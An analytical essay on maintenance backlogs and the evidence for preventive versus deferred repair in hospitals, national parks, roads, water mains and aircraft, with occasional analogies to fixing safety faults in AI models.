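That calculation depends on the underlying data being accurate, and GAO has found problems with the reliability of federal property data since 2003. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which acts as landlord to many federal agencies, reported a backlog of $3.1 billion in fiscal year 2022, according to FEDweek, and more than $6.1 billion in 2024, according to FacilitiesNet. In March 2025 it gave a figure above $17 billion. Buildings don't decay that fast, so the last two figures almost certainly measure different things.

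The English hospital series is more consistent. NHS trusts, the local organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services, estimate every year what it would cost to clear their overdue repairs. The National Audit Office found that the total, adjusted for inflation, rose from £5.6 billion in 2014-15 to £13.8 billion in 2023-24, an average of 11% a year. The auditors used a measure of inflation for the whole economy, so if building costs rose faster than other prices, some of this growth reflects higher costs rather than more overdue work. The backlog rose by £2.7 billion in 2019-20 alone, more than in the previous four years combined, and decay is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

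NHS England put the NHS maintenance backlog at £15.9 billion in 2024-25. It has since passed £17 billion, according to *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026), an article on the campaigning news site The Lowdown.

Trusts also sort the work by risk, which makes this series more informative than the American one. Work is high-risk if a trust must do it urgently to prevent catastrophic failure, major disruption to clinical services or serious safety problems. The Nuffield Trust's *The cost of NHS backlog maintenance hits an all-time high* reports that the cost of low-risk work fell by 23% in real terms between 2004 and 2021-22, while the cost of high-risk work rose by 256%. HEFMA's *Critical risk backlog soars in latest ERIC data* reports that the cost of high-risk work grew by 27.8% in 2024-25, to £3.5 billion, while the cost of the whole backlog grew by 15.7%.

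This pattern would appear if small jobs became dangerous when trusts left them undone, as the backlog claim predicts. It would also appear if trusts had finished many low-risk jobs or had begun to rate the same defects more strictly. A national total can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't track individual defects from year to year. It can also depend heavily on a few trusts. The Nuffield Trust found that three trusts held over a fifth of the English backlog in an earlier year, so a new survey at one of them could visibly change the national trend.

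### What drove the growth in the national parks

The US National Park Service provides the best record for separating real growth in a maintenance backlog from changes in how the backlog is counted, because outsiders have traced several of the changes in its method. The estimates below are from the Congressional Research Service's *National Park Service Deferred Maintenance* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Estimate at the time | In 2025 dollars | Main known change in method |
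|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.3 billion | $17.0 billion | – |
| 2020 | $14.9 billion | $19.6 billion | – |
| 2021 | $23.7 billion | $29.7 billion | 35% added to the cost of non-transport work, for design, management and legal compliance |
| 2022 | $22.3 billion | $24.6 billion | Visual condition ratings replaced the cost of open work orders |
| 2023 | $23.3 billion | $24.2 billion | New cost model for roads; about 71,000 assets counted instead of 75,000 |
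| 2024 | $23.0 billion | $23.6 billion | – |
| 2025 | $24.2 billion | $24.2 billion | – |

The estimate rose by $12.9 billion between 2016 and 2025. Inflation, the extra cost of doing the 2016 work at 2025 prices, accounts for $5.6 billion of this, which leaves real growth of $7.3 billion. The Interior Department's inspector general traced $3.7 billion of the jump in 2021 (about $4.6 billion in 2025 dollars) to the new 35% markup. If the markup still adds roughly that much, only about $2.6 billion is left, a fifth of the increase the agency reported.

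The $2.6 billion combines the effects of ageing buildings, newly acquired ones, unfinished upkeep and all the other changes in method. The figure is rough because the Park Service replaced its estimating method a year after it introduced the markup, and nobody has published what the markup adds today.

A small change in the total backlog can hide larger changes that offset each other. The Park Service said that the new cost model raised its estimate for paved roads by 36% between 2022 and 2023. Paved roads now account for $8.3 billion of the backlog. If they were near that level in 2023, the model added about $2 billion, but the total for all assets rose by only $1 billion. In that case, the estimate for everything else must have fallen, perhaps because the agency had stopped counting some 4,000 assets.

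Working out how much of the growth came from spending too little would require comparing two parts of the backlog equation, the repairs done each year and the work that newly came due. That comparison isn't possible because the Park Service does not total its spending on overdue work across all its funding sources. One of these sources, a fund Congress created for overdue repairs, gave the parks about $1.3 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. The backlog barely changed in real terms between 2022 and 2025, so new work and rising costs seem to have offset most of the repairs. Some of the money may also not have produced finished repairs yet.

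The backlog of five federal land agencies grew by 75% between 2020 and 2025, to $46.2 billion, LEGIS1 reported. This comparison makes the fund look less effective than it was, because the Park Service accounts for almost half of the increase and the period starts just before the markup.

Confusion about scope can distort reported backlog growth even more. In the newsletter post *National Park Service Maintenance Backlog Now Totals Over $35 Billion*, wessiler reported a rise of about $12 billion in little more than a year and blamed the Trump administration. The $35 billion in the title matches the $35.4 billion total for four bureaus in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Deferred Maintenance & Repair*. The Park Service is only one of those bureaus, and its own backlog rose by $1.2 billion in 2025.

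### Whether buildings with larger backlogs fail more often

Overdue repairs clearly cause some failures, such as Fern Hollow and the rail crash at Hatfield, north of London. At Hatfield, in October 2000, a cracked rail broke under an express train and killed four people. The company that owned the track already knew that the rail needed replacing. Less deadly cases are common. Parts of the ceilings at Stepping Hill hospital in Stockport came down in March 2024, and staff had to evacuate patients. Birmingham's main magistrates' court lost 4,176 courtroom days in under two years because its fire alarm system failed. The National Audit Office attributes both to poor condition and insufficient maintenance.

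Cases like these show that postponed work can cause harm, but showing that it raises failure rates requires comparing buildings with a lot of overdue work to similar buildings with little. According to official figures, failures of property and infrastructure caused about 5,400 incidents a year in NHS clinical services between 2019-20 and 2023-24. A motion in the UK Parliament put the clinical time lost to such failures at 14,596 hours. Neither number shows whether the incidents happened mainly in the hospitals with the largest backlogs. Finding that total backlogs and total incidents had risen together wouldn't help much either, since many other things about hospitals changed in the same years.

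NHS England publishes the cost of the maintenance backlog every year, along with the number of serious safety incidents that building failures cause, so a researcher could compare individual hospitals. The comparison would need to account for hospital size. Suppose one hospital has a £200 million backlog and 50 incidents a year, and another has a £20 million backlog and 10 incidents. If the first has five times the floor area, both have the same number of incidents per square metre, despite the tenfold difference in backlog.

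Correcting for size would still not show whether backlogs cause failures, because failures can also enlarge backlogs. After a ceiling collapses, a hospital will probably check its other ceilings and add them to its repair list. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the backlog first and counting only later incidents. Building age is harder to account for, because old buildings tend to have both more overdue work and more faults that no repair schedule would have prevented.

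Closures distort the comparison in the other direction. Since 2010 the prison service in England and Wales has permanently shut more than 4,100 cells because they were too dilapidated, more than its two newest prisons hold combined. Closed cells can't injure anyone, so the failure rate among the cells still in use may look steady while neglect reduces capacity.

Water mains would allow a better test, because a city has thousands of similar pipes and they break often enough to measure a failure rate. Finding that old pipes break more would not show that postponing replacement causes breaks, because a pipe can be old without being overdue, and pipes from different decades differ in material and in the ground around them. A stronger study would take pipes due for replacement in the same year and compare those the utility replaced with those it postponed for lack of money. If engineers had postponed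 the pipes they trusted most, the study would understate the harm of waiting.

A budget cut unrelated to the state of the buildings would be the closest thing to an experiment, and one is under way in England. The Lowdown reports that the government is reducing capital budgets, including the one for NHS buildings and equipment, to help pay for defence, and that most departments lose 1%. Ministers didn't base the amount on any hospital's condition, which removes one source of bias. But the cut is small and applies across the whole country, so there are no unaffected hospitals to compare with, and the effects could take years to appear. Researchers would need NHS trusts that lost clearly different amounts for reasons unrelated to their buildings.

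The size of a backlog is also probably only loosely linked to the number of failures. The cost of a repair is a poor guide to how dangerous the fault is, and some dangerous faults, like the thin plates on the I-35W bridge, are never listed. The amount of high-risk work should predict failures better than the total backlog does, but the "high-risk" label is a trust's own forecast and needs to be tested against what later breaks.

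A review for NHS England found in 2025 that 7% of maternity and neonatal facilities were at serious risk of imminent breakdown. In October 2026, a health minister confirmed that the government had not estimated the cost of repairing the units in poor condition, according to the Liberal Democrats' press release *Government “has no idea” how much it will cost*. The release also cites 14,000 safety incidents in maternity units over three years, but it doesn't give the share that the buildings caused.

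The infrastructure record supports the claim that leaving specific repairs undone leads to specific failures. There is much less support for the claim that the total amount of unfinished work predicts how often a system will fail. An AI developer would need that second claim to be true to treat the length of its safety register as a measure of danger.

### Why owners keep postponing repairs

Officials told the National Audit Office that the British backlog was growing because of years of low investment, rising costs, and many buildings wearing out at about the same time. Museums had also lost income during the pandemic. The Interior Department likewise says the largest cause of its own backlog is decades of underfunding for routine and preventive work. The budget record partly supports these explanations, although people who ask for money have an incentive to blame a lack of it.

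In 2020 the Department for Education judged that England's schools needed £5.3 billion a year. It asked for an average of £4 billion a year, because it could not expand its rebuilding programme at once, and the Treasury gave it £3.1 billion. The prison service estimated in 2024 that bringing its buildings to a fair condition would cost £2.8 billion over five years, or £560 million a year. It received £220 million for prisons and probation together for 2024-25, and up to £300 million for the year after.

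Between 2014-15 and 2018-19, the health department moved £4.3 billion from its capital budget, which Parliament had set aside for long-term investment, to day-to-day spending, partly to help hospitals whose finances had worsened. Over the same period, the maintenance backlog grew by about £2.2 billion after inflation. These figures don't show that the transfers caused all of this growth, because some of the money was reserved for other purposes and some was moved only because of a change in how the NHS pays for software. Still, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2023 that "raiding" capital budgets was an underlying cause of the poor state of NHS buildings.

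More money alone would not clear the repair backlog. The culture department left between 9% and 55% of the capital budget for its museums and galleries unspent in every year from 2014-15 to 2023-24, a total of £277 million, while the backlog grew. Delayed projects had tied up some of that money, and the museums could not switch it to repairs.

Annual budgets make maintenance backlogs worse. A department usually can't carry unspent maintenance money into the next year, and it doesn't know how much it will get then. It therefore splits large jobs into small ones and signs contracts late. Much of the work falls between January and March, when short days and bad weather slow outdoor jobs such as roof repairs. The tax authority partly avoids this by designing and approving projects in one year and building them in the next.

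The people in charge also have incentives to delay. A minister can open a new prison wing, but gets little public credit for preventing a roof leak. Preventive work costs more at first and pays off slowly, and by then the minister and senior officials have usually moved on. The Cabinet Office estimates that deferral can raise the price of a job by more than half within two to four years, but the increase falls on a successor's budget. The physical risk falls on patients, prisoners and pupils, who have no say in when repairs happen. Wallich and Douglas made a similar point about AI safety debt.

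Owners can change some of these incentives with rules, but urgent needs still compete with repairs for money. Since 2023-24, the Treasury has required any department that wants to move capital money into day-to-day spending to show that necessary maintenance will not suffer. The health department moved another £0.9 billion that year and proposed to move the same amount the next.

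## The cost of preventive and reactive maintenance

The UK Cabinet Office estimates that delay can raise the price of a job by more than half within two to four years. Other common figures are higher. Road engineers often repeat that a dollar of early treatment saves six to ten dollars later. Concrete engineers have a rule that each stage of delay multiplies the cost by five, and building managers hear that each dollar of maintenance they defer will cost four dollars later. None of these ratios comes from comparing similar structures with and without early repairs. Better studies suggest that prevention often saves money, but less than the ratios imply. The ratios are therefore weak grounds for AI developers to close almost every safety gap at once, even if maintenance costs for AI follow the same pattern.

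### Where the ratios come from

*$1 in Pavement Preservation Saves $6 to $10 in Future Expenditures*, from TSP2, a US programme that promotes the upkeep of roads and bridges, cites only one study to support its headline. In that 1997 study, Michigan's transport department found early treatment "more than six times as cost-effective" as major repairs. Michigan had spent $80 million on early treatments since 1992, and estimated that without them it would have needed $700 million of major work to bring the roads to the same condition. The $700 million is a projection, since the state had treated the roads.

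TSP2's *Texas DOT Reaps Large Savings from Aggressive Pavement Management* (2011) reports a large saving calculated in a similar way. After Texas stepped up maintenance, another 5% of its network, or 9,800 lane-miles (a lane-mile is one mile of one traffic lane), was in good condition or better. Analysts multiplied the 9,800 by $400,000, the cost of rehabilitating one lane-mile, and got $3.92 billion. This calculation assumes that all of those lane-miles would otherwise have needed rehabilitation, and it leaves out the cost of the extra maintenance.

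Equipment World's *Pavement preservation takes aim at interstates* attributes the six-to-ten figure to a research centre at Michigan State University, and says that a dollar of treatment can "eliminate or delay" that much later spending. Delaying a cost is worth much less than eliminating it. Suppose a dollar spent today postpones a $6 job by five years, and the agency uses a discount rate of 4%, which means it counts a cost as about 4% smaller for each year of delay. The job then costs $4.93 in today's money, so the dollar has saved $1.07, barely more than the treatment cost.

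Six to ten also appears as a ratio of prices in ForConstructionPros' *Pay Me Now...Or Pay Me (More) Later*, which quotes a California report in which early treatment costs $1–6 per square yard and rehabilitation costs six to ten times more. But expensive work usually lasts longer. *Eco-based Pavement Lifecycle Maintenance Scheduling Optimization for Equilibrated Networks*, by Liu, Du and colleagues, cites California figures from 2015. Preventive and minor corrective work cost $115,000 per lane-mile and added four to seven years of life, while replacing the road's structure cost $894,000, about eight times as much, and gave at least 20 years. Per year of life, the early work cost $16,000–29,000 and replacement cost at most $45,000, or 1.6 to 2.7 times as much. TSP2's *Changing Course to Preserve America's Roads* (2012) makes a claim closer to this range, putting the cost of keeping a road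 in good condition at "substantially less than half" the cost of letting it deteriorate and then making major repairs.

The rule about concrete is W. R. de Sitter's "law of fives", which he presented at a workshop in Copenhagen in 1983, according to Amusement Logic, a construction-sector company. He divided a concrete structure's life into four phases: design and construction, upkeep before the steel inside corrodes, repair once corrosion has begun, and renovation once it is widespread. A dollar spent in the first phase is equivalent to $5 spent in the second, $25 in the third and $125 in the fourth. This is a rule of thumb, and in *Costs for Service Life Optimization Part I*, Heim quotes de Sitter's warning that the figures "must not be taken too exactly".

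The law also doesn't specify how long a phase lasts, which an owner needs to know before deciding whether to wait. A fivefold increase over 10 years is like borrowing at 17% a year, but over 25 years it is less than 7%, and some investments would return more than that. Knott Lab, an engineering firm, applies the law to buildings in general, claiming that after ten years of neglect, repairs cost five times as much as the maintenance would have. De Sitter's reasoning was about steel corroding inside concrete, so there is no obvious reason for the same factor to hold for a boiler or a roof.

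Resourceful Finance Pro's *Putting off maintenance now could cost 4x more later* attributes the claim that each dollar of deferred maintenance leads to four dollars in later costs to a Pacific Partners Consulting Group study of schools and universities. The average school spent 0.2% of its buildings' replacement value on maintenance each year, and needed 1.5–2.7% for capital repairs. These estimates come from real institutions, but averages can't show how much of the repair cost came from skipped maintenance, because old buildings would need large repairs even with good upkeep. Piper's *5 Hidden Costs of Deferring Maintenance* repeats the ratio as a general rule for every dollar saved.

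The engineering firm Walter P Moore uses a formula that can't be right, because its result depends on the unit of money. The formula squares the cost of the original repair to get the cost of a failure. If a $10,000 repair is neglected, the failure costs $100 million when calculated in dollars but $100,000 when calculated in thousands of dollars.

### The pavement condition curve

The road ratios reflect a curve that shows how a pavement's condition changes with age. Pavement Interactive's *Pavement Life-Cycle* shows condition falling by about 40% over the first 75% of the pavement's life and by another 40% over the next 17%, more than four times as fast. The decline speeds up because water gets in through large cracks and weakens the ground underneath, and freezing can widen the cracks. Sealing small cracks early keeps the water out. Pavement Interactive says that waiting even two or three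 years beyond the best time for rehabilitation makes it four to five times as expensive. The only source it lists is a 1997 training videotape.

The mechanism is sound, but real roads may not follow the curve closely. In *Road Performance Goes Under The Microscope* (January 1999), Boyer, Hensley and Palmer reported early results from a pavement database at the Asphalt Institute, an industry body with an interest in finding that asphalt lasts. They did not see the steep late drop, and a different curve fitted the data better. They suggested that timely maintenance might explain this, in which case the textbook curve would describe neglected roads.

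Research for GDOT, Georgia's transport department, gives a more useful measurement of how long a new surface lasted on busy roads when the state had let the old one decline too far. For every 5 points that the old surface's rating had dropped below 70 before resurfacing, the new surface lost more than 10% of its effective life, or about a year. Waiting until the rating reached 60 would therefore shorten the new surface's life by two or more years out of roughly ten. That is a real loss, but far from a fourfold increase, and the state also got some extra years out of the old surface. The figure does not cover roads too decayed for resurfacing to save.

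### Why repairing the worst roads first can backfire

Many road agencies repair their worst roads first until the year's money runs out. This can leave the whole network in worse condition if treating a fair road costs much less than rebuilding a poor one.

Suppose an agency has 100 lane-miles of road, 60 fair and 40 poor. Without treatment, 12 of the fair lane-miles become poor each year, so all 60 are poor after five years. Treatment costs $115,000 per lane-mile and keeps a fair road fair for five more years. Rebuilding a poor road costs $894,000 per lane-mile, and the rebuilt road lasts 20 years. These are the California prices, and the five-year extension is chosen from the range for early treatment. The agency has $1.38 million a year, enough to treat 12 lane-miles or rebuild about 1.5.

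| Strategy | Fair or better at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the worst roads first | 60 | 8 | 15 | 31 |
| Treat fair roads, as often as needed | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Treat each fair road twice, then rebuild | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |

After five years, the agency that rebuilds the worst roads has 8 lane-miles in acceptable condition, and the agency that treats fair roads has 60. The gap narrows later because rebuilt roads last longer. The bottom row assumes that a road can take only two treatments before it needs rebuilding. Under that limit, the agency that treats fair roads has fewer acceptable roads by year 20 than the agency that started with the worst. It has still provided more acceptable road over the whole period, about 850 lane-mile-years compared with 470.

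The result depends on how long treatments last. If each one added less than about 2.6 years, rebuilding would add more years of road life for the same money. If the agency treats only fair roads, people who live along the 40 poor lane-miles will also wait at least ten years for any repair. If some of those roads are dangerous, the agency can't leave them that way to improve its average.

In 2003, Zimmerman and Peshkin compared treating roads early with fixing the worst roads first, using a road network in North Carolina. According to Liu, Du and colleagues, the study found that early treatment took time to show benefits but eventually improved average road condition much more. Agencies still choose the worst roads first because the rule is simple and because they believe the public would not support ignoring bad roads to work on decent ones. Federal funding rules in the United States also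 encouraged this practice, according to Equipment World.

An AI developer who spends the whole safety budget on whatever draws the most complaints follows much the same rule. That could be a mistake, depending on whether the backlog claim holds for AI.

### What comparative studies have found

Among recent studies, BITRE's *The economics of road maintenance* (2023), from an Australian government research bureau, gives the most detailed comparison. It uses a computer model with data from 2,034 segments of seven highways, 1,977 km in total. For each segment, the model compared 581,485 possible 40-year maintenance plans to find the one with the lowest combined cost to the road agency and road users. Rough roads cost users money through slower trips, extra fuel, wear on vehicles and accidents.

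BITRE then calculated the cost of spending less now and paying for the damage later. It treated the postponed spending as a loan and found an interest rate of 20–30% a year in its examples. In the backlog equation, this means old work becomes much more expensive every year. The Cabinet Office's estimate implies a roughly similar rate of about 11–22% a year, although it concerns British government buildings rather than Australian roads.

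The best plan called for A$186 million of work in the first year, compared with an average of A$75 million a year over the first 20 years. However, the agency could postpone a substantial part of this backlog at little cost if it chose the right jobs. In the model, tighter budgets meant delaying jobs that could not wait, and losses rose steeply. The tightest budgets also raised the agency's own long-run costs. BITRE therefore advises against measuring underfunding by the size of the first-year backlog.

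Most of the loss fell on drivers. In one comparison, the agency cut its spending over 20 years by 18%, mainly by rehabilitating half as much road in the first ten years. Each dollar it saved cost users an average of $2.30, which would not appear in the agency's own accounts. For bridges, *Life Cycle Cost Benefit LCCB Analysis of Bridges* (2008) reports that costs to users are sometimes more than ten times the cost of the repair.

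These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how roads decay and on the discount rate. Raising the discount rate makes future repairs look cheaper, and it moved more of the work later in the model's recommended schedule.

The best evidence from real roads comes from an experiment in Alabama and Minnesota. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers applied many treatments to stretches of working road and left other stretches untreated (Vargas-Nordcbeck, Geib and colleagues, 2024, *Findings from the Pavement Preservation Group (PG) Study*). The experiment has 145 test sections, according to Roads & Bridges' *Treatment Research*, and most treatments have stayed in place without further work, some for as long as 12 years.

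Brenes-Calderon, Vargas-Nordcbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Performance, Economic, and Environmental Benefits of Pavement Preservation Treatments*, analysed how rough road sections became in Minnesota and Alabama. In Minnesota, where the ground freezes, roads got steadily rougher and the treatments slowed this down. Selected treatments cut the cost of the extra fuel that vehicles burn on rough roads by 54–57%, and busy roads benefited most. In Alabama, even untreated sections showed no clear trend in roughness, so there was little for a treatment to slow. An earlier national experiment had also found no significant difference in roughness between treated and untreated roads in places without frost. Treatment may still reduce cracking in those places, but the savings measured in Minnesota can't be assumed for every road.

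Road agencies often don't know what their maintenance achieves. California's transport department, Caltrans, acknowledged in 2020 that it had not quantified the effect of its routine and preventive work on the condition of its roads and bridges. Caltrans' *Quantifying the Benefits of Routine and Preventive Maintenance* (2020) asked other agencies how they did it, and 16 people in nine states replied. Three reported a method for estimating cost savings. Wyoming had checked its records and could not confirm that the treatments changed how fast its roads deteriorated, though poor records could hide a real effect. The Transportation Research Board's *A guide to incorporating maintenance costs into a transportation asset management plan* (2023) reports that several states still had trouble showing a clear connection between maintenance spending and condition.

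### When age does not predict failure

All of this assumes that the item being maintained wears out. Airlines once assumed that nearly every aircraft part did, so they overhauled parts at fixed ages, believing that more frequent overhauls meant fewer failures. According to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines in 1974 to report on how airlines planned maintenance. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap published the report in 1978.

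Nowlan and Heap plotted how the chance of failure changed with age for many types of aircraft component. Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* reports that about 89% had no age at which wear set in, and only 4% followed the bathtub curve. WBDG, an American building design guide, quotes their conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the age.

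Replacing a part early doesn't make failure less likely if the part's failure rate doesn't change with age. For example, if a $200 pump has a 20% chance of failing in any year, whatever its age, replacing it every January costs $200 a year and leaves that chance unchanged.

Airlines responded by asking what would happen if each part failed, since a failed brake matters more than a dead reading lamp. They also began asking whether the part gave some warning, such as vibration, a leak or metal particles in the oil. If it did, mechanics could inspect it often enough to catch the warning in time and replace it only then. Airlines kept scheduled replacement for parts that wore out at a predictable age. For other parts that gave no warning, they could wait for a failure if it would do little harm. If the failure would be dangerous, the designers had to change the part or add a backup.

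This approach, called reliability-centred maintenance, greatly reduced scheduled work. The maintenance programme for the DC-8 airliner required overhauls of 339 items at fixed intervals, while the one for the later and larger DC-10 required overhauls of 7.

The 89% figure comes from aircraft components, and Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance* warns against applying it to machines such as haul trucks, crushers and slurry pumps. According to AVweb, the finding doesn't cover the aircraft's structure. Bridges and pavements are structures, and they corrode and crack with age and use. Records of this kind may also be biased, because if an airline retires a part at 5,000 hours, its records can't show wear that would have begun at 8,000.

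The change in attitude may transfer to AI models better than the percentage does. According to Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, the US Navy used to set many submarine maintenance intervals by manufacturers' recommendations and collective judgement. Its engineers must now show evidence that a component becomes less reliable with age before they schedule its replacement.

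By that standard, there is little case for retraining an unchanged AI model merely because six months have passed.

### When waiting is cheaper

A simple condition shows when it is cheaper to put off a repair for a year:

gC + pH < rC

C is the cost of the repair today, g is the yearly growth in that cost, and r is the discount rate. H is the harm from a failure, and p is the chance that waiting leads to one during the year. The left side is the expected cost of waiting, and the right side is what the owner gains by keeping the money for another year.

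Suppose a repair costs $10,000, with g at 2% and r at 5%. Waiting gains $500 and adds $200 to the price, so waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm is below $300. With a 1% chance of a failure that does $20,000 of damage, the expected harm is $200 and the owner should wait. If the chance is the same but the failure would do $100,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1,000 and the owner should repair now.

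Waiting is therefore most attractive when a failure does little harm, when the repair isn't getting more expensive, or when the owner will soon retire the asset. Prevention is worthwhile when damage spreads, as it does when water gets under a cracked road, or when a failure costs far more than the repair. It also has to work, so an owner gains nothing by trying to prevent wear in a part that doesn't wear, or by treating a road that already needs rebuilding.

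AI developers often replace a model within months, which is a reason to wait rather than fix the current one. If the next model arrives in two months without the fault, waiting makes sense for a fault like an odd verbal habit. It doesn't make sense if a chatbot mishandles overdoses, because two months of harm could far outweigh the cost of the fix. The next model may also inherit the fault, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins. The calculation is right only if H includes harm to everyone, not just the developer's losses.

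## Repairs that cause new failures in roads, pipes, aircraft and software

A repair can cause new damage, which a comparison between the cost of repairing now and the cost of waiting leaves out. A crew that digs up a street to mend a pipe may weaken the street, a mechanic may leave a part loose after an inspection, and a programmer who fixes one bug may write another. A narrow safety fix to an AI model is more like these cases than like a neglected bridge, because someone did act, but only on a small part of the system.

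Failures often cluster around earlier repairs. The repairs may have done damage, or they may have been incomplete and left the original cause in place. They may also have made no difference, and the place is simply a weak spot that fails often and therefore gets repaired often. Each explanation predicts a different pattern, and only repair damage is a reason to make fewer repairs.

| Explanation | Failure rate after the repair | What tends to fail next |
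|---|---|---|
| Repair damage | Higher than before | Parts that the crew handled or disturbed |
| Incomplete repair | About the same as before | The same part, in the same way |
| Weak spot | About the same as before | Anything exposed to the same bad conditions |

### Trenches in city streets

Water, gas and telephone companies dig trenches in streets to reach their pipes and cables, then refill the trenches and patch the pavement. Digging can loosen the ground that supports the pavement on either side, so the street may be weaker afterward even if the patch is neat.

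The City of Pacifica, in California, looked for this effect in 15 years of pavement records. Streets with cuts deteriorated more than streets without them in every age group, except for residential streets over ten years old with only small cuts. Where cuts covered more than a tenth of a section, its condition score was 30% lower on average. The city estimated that cuts shorten the remaining life of pavement by about 33% if it is less than ten years old and 17% if it is older. At those rates, a new street with 15 years left would lose five years, and an old one with six years left would lose one.

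Comparing streets of similar age is sensible, because older streets are in worse condition and have had more time to be cut open. But the ground under a street with a leaking pipe may also be wet, which would damage the pavement even if nobody dug it up.

Comparing pavement within one street addresses part of this problem. The City of Los Angeles (2018) compared pavement inside the trench, pavement outside it and control pavement. *Impact Assessment and Damage Fee Development for Pavement Utility Cuts* reports surface and structural measurements at 24 sites in Davis, California. Cuts had caused surface or structural damage at 23 sites, including 16 with both, and had lowered the condition score by an average of 5.1 points. If pavement beside a trench is weaker than pavement farther along the same street, digging is the most likely cause, although a local patch of bad ground could also explain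 it. Measurements taken before the trench was dug would make the evidence more convincing.

The cities also have a financial interest in high damage estimates, because they can then charge utility companies more. Pacifica and Davis used their studies to set fees for these companies, and Toronto wanted a fee that was "technically justified and legally defensible", according to Capano, a manager in the city's transport department.

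Utility companies dig these trenches to work on a pipe or cable, not to repair the road. So the closest AI equivalent is an ordinary update that weakens safety training as a side effect, as in the wear claim.

### Water mains that break again

Goulter and Kazemi (1988), in *Spatial and temporal groupings of water main pipe breakage in Winnipeg*, found that 22% of water main breaks in Winnipeg were within 1 metre of another break, and 46% were within 20 metres. Of the breaks within 1 metre of another, 42% came within a day of the first break in their group, or about 9% of all breaks.

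Corrosive or shifting soil can explain why breaks occur close together, but not why so many come within a day, since the soil is just as bad for the rest of the year. A brief event must also be involved. The repair crew may have disturbed the pipe while digging, or caused a pressure surge when they turned the water back on. But a sudden frost could also crack a pipe in two places, and a crew could repair one crack and miss the other. The timing therefore makes repair damage plausible but doesn't prove it.

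A much larger study that followed pipes for longer, *Conceptual Water Main Failure Risk* (Hammond et al., 2024), analysed 17,433 breaks between 1997 and 2021 at a California utility that serves 1.4 million people. Of about 200,000 pipe segments, roughly 5% broke at least once, 1.8% at least twice and 0.8% at least three times. So about 36% of the segments that broke once broke again, and about 44% of those that broke twice broke a third time.

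Weak pipes alone could produce these figures, without any damage from repairs. Suppose a town has 1,000 pipes. 900 are sound and never break, and 100 lie in bad ground and each have a 40% chance of breaking in any decade. In the first decade 40 pipes break, which is 4% of the total. In the second decade 16 of those 40 break again, or 40%. A repaired pipe is then ten times as likely to break as the average pipe, even though the repairs did no harm. Comparing the repaired pipes with the 60 others in bad ground would show this, because those also break at a rate of 40%.

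Hammond and colleagues therefore also looked at timing. The break rate was highest soon after a break and took roughly 5 to 15 years to settle, depending on the pipe material. For cast iron, each further break raised the rate by more than the one before. They described this with a formula from earthquake research, where one event can set off others:

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ α e^(−γ(t − tₖ))

Here λ(t) is the pipe's failure rate at time t, and μ(t) is its background rate, which depends on things like the pipe's diameter, age and soil. Each earlier break, at time tₖ, raises the failure rate by α, and this increase fades at a speed set by γ. For all three pipe materials in the study, the increase was too large to be chance.

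The jump still doesn't prove that repairs cause damage. If μ leaves out something that makes a pipe weak, a break reveals that weakness, and the formula wrongly treats it as a jump. The average rate would also fall with time since the last break, because the weakest pipes break again first, just as AI agents fail early on the hardest tasks. Adding the jump improved the predictions in some cases and worsened them in others.

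Even a real jump could come from the break itself, for example if escaping water washes away the soil around the pipe. A break and its repair happen at almost the same time, so a utility can't tell from the dates which one caused the jump. It could learn more by comparing repair methods on similar breaks and recording whether the next break falls inside the stretch the crew dug up.

The study's data also suggest that pipes differ greatly from one another. The failure rate of cast-iron pipes rose until they were about 70 years old and then fell considerably. Pipes don't get stronger with age, so the most likely explanation is that the utility had already replaced most of the weak ones, though gaps in the old records may contribute.

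### Aircraft just after an inspection

Weak spots are easier to rule out as the cause of failures after maintenance when the maintenance follows a fixed schedule, because sound and unsound machines then get the same attention. The best-known example is British aircraft in the Second World War. In July 1943, two Liberator squadrons in Northern Ireland had about 40 aircraft but could fly only about 20 at a time (Ignizio, 2010, *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness*). C. H. Waddington, a biologist who did military research during the war, and his colleagues counted unscheduled repairs by the number of flying hours since the last scheduled inspection.

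Repairs rose just after an inspection and then declined to about 6 per 10 flying hours. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". He also found no sign that breakdowns became more common after 40 to 50 hours, when the next inspection was coming due. If the parts had been wearing out, breakdowns should have become more common.

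An incomplete inspection would have left the breakdown rate unchanged, so the rise suggests that inspections caused damage. But Waddington's claim that harm was the only possible cause was too strong. Crews may look harder for faults just after an inspection, and a simple count of repairs also falls if fewer aircraft reach the later hours, for instance because some have been lost.

Ignizio reports that the changes that followed, including longer intervals between inspections and clearer instructions, increased the effective size of the fleet by more than 60%. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), describes a five-month trial with a squadron of Whitley aircraft. In three of those months, the squadron flew 61% more per aircraft than its previous best. But the history attributes this largely to better flight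 planning, which kept the mechanics fully occupied, and says the maintenance organisation otherwise changed little. If this trial is the source of the 60% figure, the gain is not evidence that the old inspections were harmful.

A recent study of small private aircraft in the United States deals better with the counting problem. Every aircraft flies its first hour after an inspection, but many fly only 20 or 30 hours before the next one, so more accidents of every kind will happen in the early hours even if inspections are perfect. Scarpazza and Hutter, whose work the pilots' association AOPA describes, started from 16,635 accidents and serious incidents between 2008 and 2024 for which investigators knew the time since the last inspection. They compared accidents caused only by the aircraft with accidents caused only by human error. A loose part can't explain a pilot's misjudgement, so the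 timing of the human-error accidents shows how the flying hours were distributed.

The risk of an accident caused by the aircraft was 33.8% above normal in the first hour after an inspection, and stayed above normal for at least 31 hours. This is good evidence that inspections introduce some faults, but it doesn't show that aircraft would be safer without inspections. If the extra risk fell steadily from 34% to zero over 31 hours, it would add up to the normal risk of about five hours of flying. An inspection that lowered the risk over the next 100 hours by more than about 5% would still reduce the total risk.

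An AI developer that releases updates on a fixed schedule could make a similar comparison between the days before and just after an update. It would need a control equivalent to the human errors, because users and attackers probably examine a model most closely when it is new.

### Software fixes that are themselves faulty

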